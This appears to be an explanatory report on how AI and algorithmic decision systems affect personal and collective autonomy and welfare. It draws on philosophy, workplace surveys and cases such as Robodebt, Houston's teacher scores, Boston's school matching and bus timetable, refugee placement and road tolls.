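# Social autonomy and collective welfare in institutions directed by AI

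## What do social autonomy and direction by AI mean?

Autonomy is self-government. Philosophers usually discuss it as a trait of individual people, but how much autonomy a person has depends a good deal on institutions, which affect what schools teach, what work is available, who may live where, and who writes the rules. Social autonomy is the autonomy that people have through their society. AI systems can now take over decisions that officials, markets and families used to make, and might make them better, so people could live well while deciding little for themselves.

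A hypothetical city lets an AI system match its residents to jobs, school places and flats based on their skills, health, family ties and tastes. After five years, nearly everyone earns more, travels less and is more content than under the old mixture of applications, waiting lists and luck. But the residents no longer choose; they accept what the system assigns. It assigns one of them, a nurse, to the hospital she would have picked, which raises the question of whether she has lost anything.

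### Personal autonomy

Personal autonomy is a person's ability to direct their life by their own reasons and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competency conditions, which cover capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which cover people's relation to their desires. On the most influential accounts, a desire is someone's own if they can reflect on it and endorse it. Freedom is closely related, but it concerns whether a person can act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the act are their own.

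The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more practical account for judging institutions. In 1986 he named three conditions for being the author of one's own life: the mental abilities to form fairly complex intentions and plan how to carry them out, adequate options, and independence, by which he meant freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, turned these conditions into questions to ask of any algorithmic tool, with two amendments. First, the conditions can come in degrees. More of each brings more autonomy, but only up to a point, since someone with too many options may be unable to decide at all. Second, some interference protects autonomy. The threat of state punishment keeps people from coercing one another, and Danaher used one piece of software to block other software that would have prevented the chapter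 from being finished.

The nurse keeps her mental abilities and nobody has lied to her, but she has lost her options. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall considers a similar person, who has few or no significant options but happens to lead the life they want. Wall even supposes that this person would get whatever they chose if they had the choice, though they have no control over whether they get it. Wall argues that anyone who finds this life lacking already accepts that living on one's own terms takes more than being satisfied. The argument relies on intuition, so it may not persuade a reader who doesn't feel that the nurse has lost anything. Still, the case distinguishes satisfaction from autonomy, because satisfaction stays high while autonomy falls.

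Removing an option does not always reduce autonomy. Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can make only trivial choices, suggests that the worth of options matters as well as their number. Wall adds that people have an interest in closing off some of their own future options, as they do when they marry, and that some options tempt people away from plans they care about. An AI system that removed some jobs from the list available to residents might leave them as autonomous as before, or more so, depending on which jobs it removed.

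A system's effect on autonomy also depends on how much of life it covers. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes an employee, Ali, who runs most of her life as she pleases but whose employer keeps giving her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. She lacks local autonomy over her work but has global autonomy over her life as a whole. Bari, by contrast, is poor and isolated and must look after relatives, cook and obey her husband, though she can largely choose how she does these things. She has local autonomy but lacks global autonomy. A system that assigned only jobs would put people roughly in Ali's position. One that assigned jobs, schools and homes together, and left people only minor choices within them, would move them towards Bari's.

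### Relational autonomy

Bari's trouble is mostly external, so it bears on relational autonomy, the view that personal autonomy depends on a person's relations to others and on social conditions. Feminist philosophers developed this view against an older ideal of the self-sufficient individual. Its modest form, that relationships help cause autonomy, is hard to deny, since people learn to think and choose for themselves from parents, teachers and friends. Baumann (2008) reported in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* that philosophers had largely stopped asking whether autonomy has social conditions and were arguing over which ones.

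The bolder, constitutive form holds that certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Its defenders rely on hard cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* collects several. One is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves cities for his career, hardly forms interests of her own, and is wholly content. If endorsing one's desires were enough for autonomy, she would be autonomous, which many philosophers cannot accept. A related case is adaptive preference, in which people adjust their wishes to a narrow life and then report that the life suits them. Jon Elster illustrated it with the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them.

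Marina Oshana, a leading defender of the constitutive view, concludes that autonomy requires actual power over the important matters in one's life, regardless of how one feels about lacking it. In Rubel and colleagues' account of her conditions, a person needs a basic level of security, the ability to differ from more powerful people without reprisal, and enough financial independence that nobody can arbitrarily cut off their income. These conditions are closely related to the idea of domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses it.

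Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, warns that if autonomy requires good social conditions, people who live in bad ones do not count as autonomous. They then lose the main protection against being overruled for their own good, although they need it most. An AI planner would make it easy to overrule such people on a large scale, because its designers could class a poor district's wishes as adaptations to poverty and discount them. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) offers a remedy, prompted by concern for people whose upbringing had kept them from becoming autonomous. It bases the right to self-determination on human capacities, including those that circumstances have held back, and treats money, law and culture as resources that autonomy needs. On this view, bad conditions count against the institution, and the people living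 in them keep their right to decide.

### The three parts of social autonomy

Most of this literature considers only individual autonomy. *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy* (Alfrink, 2025) similarly criticizes AI ethics for tending to neglect the collective side of self-government. In this report, social autonomy has three parts: the options and abilities that institutions give each person, how evenly these are spread, and joint self-rule, which is the members' power to make, question and change their shared rules.

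One part of social autonomy can rise while another falls, as a city's school places show. Suppose the city opens ten specialist schools and lets families apply to any of them. Families have more options, but those with a car and free afternoons gain most, so the options are spread less evenly. The city then switches to a lottery with free buses and one offer per child, which makes the spread even but leaves few options. Next, an AI system takes over the admissions rules and finds a way to give every family several good offers. This improves both options and spread, but the parents' vote on the rules lapses. Finally, the parents win the vote back and use it to close the specialist schools, so joint self-rule rises and options fall.

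Joint self-rule is closest to the original meaning of "autonomy", a Greek city's ability to make its own laws. Its best-known modern theorist is the philosopher and psychoanalyst Cornelius Castoriadis. In *Democracy as Procedure and Democracy as Regime* (1997), he called a society without explicit institutions an absurdity. As Klooger (2017) explains, Castoriadis held that every society creates its own institutions, but that people in almost every society hide this from themselves by crediting the institutions to some outside source that made the rules and still governs. In an autonomous society, people know that the rules are their own work and can therefore question them. By this standard, the hypothetical city's autonomy is in some danger if residents come to treat the system's matches as simply the correct answer, however good the results are.

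A single vote to put the system in charge would end the city's joint self-rule if residents could not later reverse it. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, holds that a society's autonomy requires it to authorise certain decisions, a requirement that arguments for replacing ordinary legislatures can overlook. The vote would provide a kind of authorisation. But Wall distinguishes a life that someone autonomously chose from one in which they continue to make their own decisions, and prefers the second conception because a person can freely choose to give up nearly all later choice. Joint self-rule, defined as a power to question and change the rules, is likewise a continuing power.

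### Collective welfare

Collective welfare is how well the lives of a society's members go, taken together. An optimising system needs it expressed as a number, because the system's objective is a quantity it works to make as large as possible. Designers may also set constraints, which are limits the system may not cross whatever it would gain. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use the social welfare function as a benchmark for AI that serves society as a whole and not just its operator. This function combines the welfare of all individuals under a policy into one score, and the best policy is the one with the highest score.

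Write *u*ᵢ(*x*) for the welfare of person *i* under policy *x*. The utilitarian function adds everyone up with equal weight, *W*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + …, while the maximin function, associated with John Rawls, looks only at whoever is worst off, *W*(*x*) = min *u*ᵢ(*x*). With two people and two policies:

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
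| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Policy A ranks higher by the sum and policy B by maximin. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other, because switching in either direction makes Ana or Ben worse off. The hypothetical city's switch to the AI system, which made *nearly* everyone better off, is a Pareto improvement only if it left the rest no worse off.

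The figures also depend on a decision about how one person's welfare compares with another's. Suppose the designers measure Ben's welfare in units a third the size, so that his 3 becomes 9 and his 5 becomes 15. The sum now favours B, by 20 to 18, and maximin now favours A, by 9 to 5, although nothing in either life has changed. Where a machine does the optimising, whoever writes its objective has to make that decision.

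The formulas also don't include who made the choice. If Ana and Ben's welfare under policy A is the same whether they choose it themselves or a system chooses it for them, the sum is 12 in both cases. Korinek and Balwit concede that the usual welfare functions depend only on consequences and may miss other things a society cares about. They add that even a perfectly altruistic operator becomes a dictator once the preferences it attributes to society differ from the real ones. A designer who wants autonomy to count has to account for it in each person's welfare, in a separate term of the objective, in the constraints, or in procedures outside the formula.

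### Five degrees of direction

In an AI-directed institution, an AI system makes or effectively settles decisions that bind or steer the institution's members. This direction can be light or heavy, and the nurse's case illustrates the range.

- **Information.** The system lists vacancies, pay and travel times, and she searches and applies.
- **Advice.** It ranks the hospitals for her and recommends one.
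- **Default.** It enrols her at a hospital unless she objects.
- **Allocation.** It settles who gets which post. She can turn hers down but cannot pick another.
- **Command.** She must take the post or pay a penalty.

In the first three, the nurse holds the decision right, the authority to settle the choice herself. Under allocation she keeps only a right to refuse, and under command she loses that too. The letter in the hypothetical city could be allocation or command, depending on what happens to a nurse who stays at home.

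The formal degree of direction can differ from its real effect. If a housing officer approves every recommendation within seconds, a system that is meant to advise the officer in effect allocates the tenant's housing. A default is close to a command if opting out takes a six-page form. Systems with the same degree of direction also differ in what they act on. In a typology by Gal that Danaher reports, some tools carry out preferences that users state, some offer a menu, some predict what users will want from data about other people, and some hold users to their long-term interests over their immediate ones. An allocation system that starts from a nurse's own ranking of hospitals leaves her much more say than one that guesses her ranking.

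### Five questions for any institution

The conditions so far reduce to five questions that apply equally well to a human housing office, a labour market or an AI system. An institution may do well on some questions and poorly on others. Because evenness is part of social autonomy, each question concerns the worst-placed members as well as the typical member.

1. **What options remain?** Those that count are options people have reason to value and the ability to take up. A choice between two trivial things adds almost nothing.
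2. **Can a person refuse or leave at a bearable cost?** A right to decline a job is worth little to someone who loses their home with it. Oshana's conditions of security and financial independence belong here.
3. **Does the institution give reasons, and can people challenge them?** Alfrink asks that AI systems operate transparently and include a mechanism for human override. An explanation that cannot lead to a different decision meets only half of that.
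4. **Do members have a say over the rules?** An appeal against one's own school place falls under the previous question. This one is about who decides how the city allots places at all, and whether members can change it later.
5. **Did people form their preferences without manipulation?** This is the hardest to check, because contentment is poor evidence: Elster's fox would also report that he is satisfied. A system that shapes what people see as well as what they get can raise its satisfaction scores by changing the tastes instead of serving them.

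## How much autonomy do today's institutions leave people, with and without algorithms?

Most adults already spend their working day on tasks that someone else has set. Children go to school at hours the district chose, and people who need a benefit or a flat have to meet an office's requirements. How much autonomy people lose to an algorithm depends on how much they had before. This section therefore applies the five questions about an institution first to workplaces, schools and public services run by people, and then to the same institutions when software makes the decisions.

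### Work under human managers

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that most American workers live under a dictatorship at work. She describes the ordinary firm as a society in which nearly everyone has a superior to obey. Superiors can change their orders without notice, nobody below them can vote them out, and their usual punishment is dismissal, which she likens to exile. Anderson calls a government private when it can order people about and punish them for disobeying, yet treats its decisions as none of their business. A city council also gives orders, but its voters can demand that it explain them.

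Her claim is about legal power more than daily treatment, since a considerate boss has the same legal power as a harsh one. In a preface to the Economic Policy Institute paper *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, she restates her claim that US law gives employers sweeping power over their employees, even off duty, and holds employers accountable for almost none of it.

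An American job does best on options, since most workers can apply to several employers. It does worse on refusal, because quitting means losing income and often health insurance, and the next employer has the same powers. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, and workers without a union have no vote on the rules. Manipulation is harder to observe. Rubel and colleagues imagine a subtle case in which an employer finds one employee so useful that he keeps promoting other people to management instead, and the employee gradually decides that those jobs were never attractive.

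The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Anderson in the same volume that employers compete for workers and so have to offer them freedom as well as pay, and that a firm's control over one worker often protects another, as when it dismisses a harasser. His reply is stronger for workers who can easily leave, such as an engineer with three job offers, than for a packer in a town with one warehouse, who cannot bargain over working conditions. Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, questioned whether the gig economy calls for new concepts. A courier can log off at any hour without asking, which few employees can do, yet the platform decides which orders the courier sees and how much each one pays.

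Surveys give some idea of how employers use their power. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, draws on interviews with 2,824 employees in Britain in the 2024 round of a long-running survey. Interviewers asked how much influence people had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them and to what standard. The share with high discretion, meaning that their answers averaged out at "a great deal", was 34%, down from 44% in 2012. *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*, an article from the Welsh research institute WISERD, puts the 1992 figure at 62%.

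Eighteen of the 28 points lost since 1992 were lost by 2012, and Gallie and colleagues date that earlier fall to the years before 2001. Managers then had targets, scripts and audits, but software that assigned tasks was much rarer than it is now. The other ten points were lost as this software spread, though we cannot tell from the survey whether it caused the loss.

British workers also have little collective say at work. In 2024, 74% of employees said their employer held meetings where they could express their views, but only 28% thought they could influence decisions that affected their work. Just 7% worked in teams with a real say over their tasks and also over their members, leaders or targets. Professionals and managers have far more discretion than sales staff and machine operators, and women lost more discretion than men between 2017 and 2024.

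The picture for the European Union is more mixed. The *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, for which the EU agency Eurofound interviewed 36,644 people in 35 countries, found that 21% of EU employees have neither formal representation nor meetings where they can speak up. According to Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, employers alone still set the hours of six employees in ten, but the share who can adapt their hours within limits rose from 16% in 2010 to 22% in 2024. Fewer people now have trouble taking an hour off for a family matter. But over the same period, workers lost influence over how their workplace organises its work and had less chance to apply their own ideas.

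### Schools and public services

A public office can be harder to leave than an employer. A claimant cannot take their case to a rival benefits agency, and a family that dislikes its assigned school may have to move house, pay fees or teach at home. But public offices are usually better than employers at giving reasons for their decisions. In most democracies, the law requires them to explain a refusal and lets the applicant appeal, first within the office and then to a tribunal or court. Claimants and parents have a say over the rules mainly through elections, which give little influence to people who rely on a benefit most voters have never heard of.

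How much autonomy people have also depends on which staff member handles their case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky pointed out that teachers, police officers and caseworkers make policy in practice, because they have more cases than time and must decide whom to help first. Caseworkers can bend a rule out of sympathy or lose a file out of hostility. Staff in these institutions also have more say in how their workplace is run than most workers do. Eurofound found that close to half of employees in education and public administration are regularly consulted about improving how their organisation works, compared with 30% or fewer in agriculture, commerce and transport.

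The habit of giving reasons may do more than help correct mistakes. *Institutions for Autonomy* (Pesch, 2026) calls modern institutions "regimes of autonomy", each with its own criteria for what autonomy is. In courts, schools, universities and public debate, people learn to justify their decisions in terms that others can accept, and Pesch thinks this is how they develop a moral self. Digital systems and privatised services put that at risk because they tend to take the autonomous self as given, so nobody has to give reasons for a decision. A web form that records a parent's choice of school but not the reason for it would be a small example.

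Joel Anderson had used the phrase earlier, in *Regimes of Autonomy* (2014). He compared autonomy to being able to drive, a status that people claim and others grant or dispute. Societies can set the threshold in different places and attach different entitlements to it. On this view, a benefits office that lets claimants manage their own budgets and one that pays their rent directly are applying different standards of autonomy, and the useful question is which works better. Pesch worries about which standards survive. Pesch's argument is conceptual, offers no measurements, and applies even to institutions without computers. Privatisation is one of its two examples, and the American employer who dismisses people without explanation never met the standard.

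People feel freer than this evidence might suggest. The Gallup World Poll asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, and in most rich countries a large majority say yes. But because the question is about life as a whole, a warehouse picker with global autonomy can truthfully say yes while deciding almost nothing during a shift. Adaptive preferences may also push the answers up, since people who have adjusted their wants to their options can be satisfied with less freedom. The British questions on discretion partly avoid these problems by asking about particular decisions.

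### Algorithms as managers

Algorithmic management means using software, with or without AI, to do part of a manager's job, such as drawing up rotas, handing out work or scoring performance. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The table gives the share who said their firm had at least one tool of each kind.

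| Purpose of the tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three below | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructing workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

Workers report much less algorithmic management than firms do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers in 2024 and 2025. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software automatically sets the schedules of 24% of workers and assigns tasks to 21%. Only 2% work under heavy forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management. The OECD counted a firm if it had any one of 15 tools, including software that only records working time, whereas the Joint Research Centre asked workers what happened to them. The workers' answers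 are therefore the better guide to how many people are subject to decisions that software now makes in place of a person.

Where software does direct people, its effect on their discretion seems to depend on the country. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which uses the same European survey, links some forms of algorithmic management and monitoring to less autonomy and more intense work, but almost exclusively in the EU's central and eastern members. In western members, job quality is generally no worse for workers under these systems. The paper concludes that labour market institutions probably explain the difference.

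That result would be important because it would mean that similar software reduces workers' autonomy in one legal setting and not in another. But employers in central and eastern Europe also tend to use more cameras and more intrusive monitoring, so workers there may face harsher systems as well as weaker protection. The survey also took place at one time, so it can't show whether the software reduced discretion or employers installed it in jobs that already had little.

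In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who used the tools said it was unclear who was responsible for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Such managers will struggle to give reasons to a worker who asks for them. Yet 60% thought their own decisions had improved, partly because they had more autonomy to make them. The same tool can evidently give managers more discretion while leaving the people below them with less. The OECD also reports that almost two-thirds of the firms consult workers about these systems, but the British figures suggest that consultation does not necessarily give workers influence.

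Online platforms go further. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that ratings and leaderboards affect most of the surveyed people who find work remotely through platforms, including software developers and teachers. These workers may be free to refuse any single job, but they cannot ignore how refusing affects their score.

Other software seems to widen what people can do. In 2024, 12% of EU workers used generative AI, and Eurofound's *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* links its use to less monotonous work and a greater likelihood that workers check the quality of their own output. The link is strongest among professionals and managers, who already had more discretion. But Eurofound warns that software that allocates and monitors tasks can reduce the sense of agency of employees who have no formal way to express their views. Warehouse pickers directed to each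 shelf by a headset, for example, have much less to decide than translators who choose what to ask a chatbot.

### Scoring Houston's teachers

Houston's school district used software to judge its teachers. It bought a system called EVAAS from the company SAS, which predicts each pupil's test result from earlier results and attributes the gap between prediction and outcome to the teacher. In its simplest form the score is an average over a teacher's *n* pupils:

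score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (actual result − predicted result)

If a teacher has three pupils, and two beat their predictions by 4 points and 1 point while the third falls short by 2, the teacher's score is 1. The real model is much more complicated because it must handle missing tests, shared classes and small numbers of pupils. The district wanted faster growth in test results and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers the system rated ineffective.

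Teachers could challenge a dismissal but had no real way to challenge the score behind it. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and nobody in the district could recompute a score. Even known mistakes were hard to fix, because each score depended on the others and correcting one meant rerunning the whole analysis. The teachers' union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational use, but he let the union pursue its claim that secret scores denied teachers a fair process. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

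The district already had the power to dismiss teachers, and pressure over test results came from state and federal policy. The software added a judgement that nobody present could explain. A teacher who disagrees with her principal can ask which lesson went badly, and the people hearing her case can weigh the answer. Principals can be unfair too, and a statistical score might have protected a good teacher from a hostile principal if she had been able to check it.

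### Boston's school timetable

Boston tried to optimise each school's start time, which affects whole families. The city's school district already used a program by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to plan its buses. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes how the program assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into routes and assigns vehicles to the routes. One bus can serve several schools if they start at different times, so start times and bus routes have to be planned together. The researchers looked for a timetable that would let teenagers sleep later and get young children home earlier while saving money on buses.

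In December 2017 the school committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved the policy behind the plan. Families then learned that most schools would start at a different time, with some primary schools starting at 7:15 in the morning. Parents packed public meetings, and the district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month. Families stopped the plan by acting together, although a single family could have refused its start time only by changing schools.

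In 2019 the education news site K-12 Dive quoted Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, as saying, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." This is probably true, but it makes the protest sound like a mistake. A parent whose shift starts at seven knows about problems with a new timetable that an average gain in teenagers' sleep doesn't measure. The plan may still have been better for the city as a whole, but its opponents were entitled to ask who had decided how to weigh an hour of a teenager's sleep against a parent's job.

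These families had never chosen the old timetable, so the algorithm hadn't taken a choice away from them. Officials had put that timetable together over decades, and many teenagers started school earlier than doctors recommend. Withdrawing the plan kept those early starts. Protest gave parents a kind of veto, but those with free evenings and a confident manner can use it more easily, and they may not be the ones the old timetable served worst.

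The district kept the routing program, which had already cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. Hardly anyone cares which bus follows which route, as long as theirs arrives. Optimising the routes saved money without taking away a decision that families wanted to make.

### Placing refugees

Most refugees who resettle in the United States have not chosen their city. If they have relatives in the country, a resettlement agency tries to place them nearby. Otherwise, its staff traditionally picked a town where the local office had room and suitable services. A family could turn down resettlement, which might mean more years in a camp, or move after arriving and risk losing local help.

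In 2018 the refugee resettlement agency HIAS began using a program called Annie to suggest placements. Annie estimates how likely each refugee is to find work soon after arriving in each town, then searches for the set of placements with the highest expected employment. Suppose the Haddad family has a predicted 0.6 jobs in Pittsburgh and 0.5 in Toledo, the Osman family has 0.5 in Pittsburgh and 0.1 in Toledo, and each town has room for one family. Both families would do best in Pittsburgh. The program suggests sending the Osmans there and the Haddads to Toledo, because the expected total is 1.0 jobs, compared with 0.7 for the reverse.

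Constraints keep families together and match them to places with the right language support or medical care. Staff can override any suggestion. When the designers ran the program on past arrivals, predicted employment was 22% to 38% higher than under the placements staff had made. Other researchers tested a similar method on records from the United States and Switzerland and estimated gains of roughly 40% to 70%. These are estimates of what would have happened, and the measure is narrow, since a trained pharmacist who quickly gets a job in a meat plant counts as a success.

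The refugees lost very little autonomy to the program, since someone else had already been choosing their town. A family that finds work sooner has more money and more options, including the option to move. But neither the staff nor the program started from the refugees' own ranking of towns. The algorithm improved the results of the decision while leaving the same people in control of it. Placement can take refugees' preferences into account. A German pilot called Re:Match has placed Ukrainian refugees using both their stated preferences and what towns could offer.

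### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Optimisation did the most damage where the institution was trying to recover money from the people it was supposed to help. The Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt was meant to save public money by finding people who had received too much in benefits. It used very simple arithmetic. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's figures were annual, so the scheme divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

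This gives the wrong answer for many people. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then is out of work and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claims. Her annual pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights and sends her a debt.

She had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from several years before and from employers that no longer existed. People who appealed sometimes won. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The individual right of appeal worked as intended, but the rule stayed in place because the government neither challenged his decisions in a higher court nor applied them to everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish such rulings,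 so most people with debts never heard of them.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people. After a settlement, refunds, cancelled debts and compensation totalled about A$1.8 billion. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" and heard from families who linked it to suicides.

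Automation was only partly to blame. Ministers chose the savings target, and officials chose to reverse the burden of proof and continued after warnings about the law. Human staff had sometimes averaged incomes before the scheme began, but they had usually checked with employers first. Checking took time, which limited how many people a bad inference could affect. The automated scheme removed the person who might have noticed that the woman had lost her job. The department had been handling about 20,000 such cases a year, and at its height the scheme started about that many in a week.

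### Matching pupils to schools

Boston's school district also uses an algorithm that most families accept. Parents rank schools by preference, the district sets priorities for each school, such as for siblings of current pupils, and a program makes the assignments. An older program, used until 2005, put parents who ranked schools honestly at a disadvantage. An example with three pupils and three schools, each with one place, shows how.

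| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | North | South | West |
| Eli | North | South | West |
| Farah | South | North | West |

At North, Eli has priority over Dina, and Dina over Farah. At South, Dina comes first, then Farah, then Eli. The old program filled as many first choices as it could and made those places final. Eli got North and Farah got South. Dina missed North, and South was already full, so she went to West despite having the highest priority at South. Her parents would have done better to list South first, even though they preferred North. Some parents knew this and met to compare tactics, while others listed their true preferences and lost places they could have had.

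The replacement is deferred acceptance, a method that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It keeps every place provisional until the end:

1. Each pupil applies to their first choice. Eli provisionally gets North and Farah gets South, and Dina misses out.
2. Dina applies to South, where she has priority over Farah, so she takes the place.
3. Farah applies to North, but Eli has priority there.
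4. Farah applies to West, which has a free place, and all three assignments become final.

Dina now loses nothing by listing North first. In general, if families can rank as many schools as they like, no family can get a better place by misreporting its preferences. Limiting how many schools they can list weakens this guarantee, because parents may then drop a popular school to make room for a safe one.

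New York adopted a version for its high schools in 2003. The number of pupils who ended up at schools they had not applied to fell from about 30,000 in the last year of the old process to about 3,000 in the first year of the new one, although the number of good schools hadn't changed. The new process stopped some pupils from holding several offers while others had none. It also let pupils rank up to twelve schools, whereas before they could apply to only five.

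This algorithm makes the decision and still widens people's options. It uses the preferences that families submit to look for an assignment in which no pupil loses a place they wanted to someone with a weaker claim. It doesn't optimise an outcome such as employment or test scores. A family can decline the result and look elsewhere. They can also understand a refusal, because every pupil who got into that school had a higher priority or a better lottery number. Farah still gets her last choice, because somebody has to go to West until it improves.

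The method couldn't have settled Boston's start times, however carefully the district had collected preferences. Two children can go to different schools, but all the children at one school have to start at the same time. Families who want different hours need some way of deciding together, and any formula that decides for them has to weigh some people's wishes against others'. Where an institution can give different people different things, it can rely mostly on their own rankings.

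Matching also depends on shared rules, since someone must decide which schools appear on each family's list and who gets priority. Boston reconsidered those rules in 2012. Officials and outsiders submitted plans, and a committee of residents held public meetings and compared simulations of each plan. In 2013 the committee chose a plan by Peng Shi, an MIT doctoral student who had listened to parents at the meetings. Each family's new list included some of the better schools within reach. Researchers at Northeastern University evaluated the plan in 2018 and found that children travelled shorter distances but that access to good schools had not become more equal, partly because Black and Hispanic pupils tended to live near fewer of them.

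## What would a well-run AI-guided society ask people to give up?

Better engineering and more careful officials would have prevented most of the harm from Robodebt and Houston's teacher scores. Suppose a city's AI system predicts accurately, its operators want residents to do well, and nobody profits on the side. Residents would still have to give up some choices, because the system can't plan for them without making those choices itself. How many they give up depends mostly on how the city gets people to follow the plan.

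### From data to compliance

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes how to build such a planner. Its designers specify what it will distribute, whom its decisions affect, and its goals and constraints. They then write formulas for each person's benefit and for the social welfare function, train a model to predict the missing facts, and solve for the best allocation. The paper's example is a bank with a limited budget for mortgages. In the simplest version, an applicant's benefit is the size of the loan multiplied by the predicted probability of repaying it.

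Applicants first give up control over what the bank knows about them. Someone who keeps a divorce or an illness private may get a worse prediction, and if nearly everyone else discloses such things, silence starts to look like a bad sign. The bank also learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, as Kasy (2024) points out in *The Political Economy of AI*. The usual remedy is to experiment by sometimes departing from the current best guess to see what happens. A competent planner for a whole city would need to do this with jobs and schools, so some residents would spend a year in a job assigned to them partly to collect data. People experiment with their own lives too, but they choose the experiment and can stop it.

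The objective an AI system maximises determines whose gains count for more. Suppose Ruth and Sam both want a bank's last loan of $100,000, and the model gives Ruth a 0.9 chance of repaying and Sam 0.8. Multiplying the loan by each chance gives Ruth 90,000 and Sam 80,000, so Ruth gets the loan if the bank counts their benefits equally. If the bank multiplies Sam's benefit by 1.25 because he is poorer, his figure rises to 100,000 and he gets the loan. Both rules are defensible, but neither applicant chose which one the bank uses. Kasy argues more generally that members of a society want different things, so a system that maximises any single objective almost always creates winners and losers. Unless residents set the weights themselves, they lose some of their power to govern themselves jointly.

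An AI that plans for a whole city compares the options that people would otherwise compare themselves. In a labour market, a nurse weighs pay against travel and colleagues and decides for herself where to work. The plan cannot assign her a job without considering other people's, because moving her to another hospital displaces someone else, who may then have to change flats and move their children to another school. Coordinating people more closely can bring larger gains, but a single refusal then disrupts more people.

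So far, nobody has had to follow the plan. The city could publish it as advice, charge people for departing from it, or order them to comply. A simple traffic problem shows how differently these methods affect people.

### Two roads and a toll

In a modern version of a problem the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920, 1,000 drivers cross a town every morning. The old road always takes an hour. The new road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so the journey lasts 15 minutes if a quarter take it and an hour if they all do. Because the new road is never slower than the old one, everyone takes it, and everyone's journey lasts an hour.

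The average journey, in hours, is

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*²

This is lowest when *x* is one half, where it equals 0.75. The best plan therefore sends 500 drivers down each road and cuts the average from 60 minutes to 45. It is a Pareto improvement, since half the drivers save 30 minutes and nobody's journey gets longer. But the other half still spend an hour on the old road, and any of them could save almost half an hour by switching. Better information wouldn't keep them there, because they all knew the travel times when they crowded onto the new road.

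An AI planner could maintain the split by ordering each driver onto a road, but a toll can maintain it while leaving everyone free to take either road on any morning. When 500 cars are using the new road, one more car delays each of them by 3.6 seconds, or half an hour in total. Drivers ignore this delay because it falls on other people. If the town charges a toll that drivers value at half an hour, the 30-minute drive on the new road plus the toll is as bad for them as the drive on the old road. When too many drivers choose the new road, it becomes the worse choice and some go back.

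The toll alone leaves drivers no better off, because it offsets all the time they save on the new road. The gain goes to the town as revenue, and drivers benefit only if the town spends it on them or returns it. The table shows journey times in minutes, with the toll converted to minutes and added, and any refund converted and subtracted.

| Arrangement | Half the drivers | The other half | Average |
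|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Orders | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Toll, town keeps the money | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Toll, town shares the money equally | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Taking turns, over two days | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Real drivers don't all value time equally. Suppose half would pay $40 to save an hour and the rest only $10. A $10 toll on the faster road produces the same split, because saving half an hour is worth $20 to the first group and $5 to the second. The toll also puts the drivers who will pay most for speed on the faster road. A planner giving orders could do that only if it knew who they were. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have. A cleaner who is late for a shift may be in more of a hurry than a lawyer on the way to lunch, and still take the old road. Her equal share of the revenue is $5, as much as she would have paid to save the half hour, but she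 still gets to work late.

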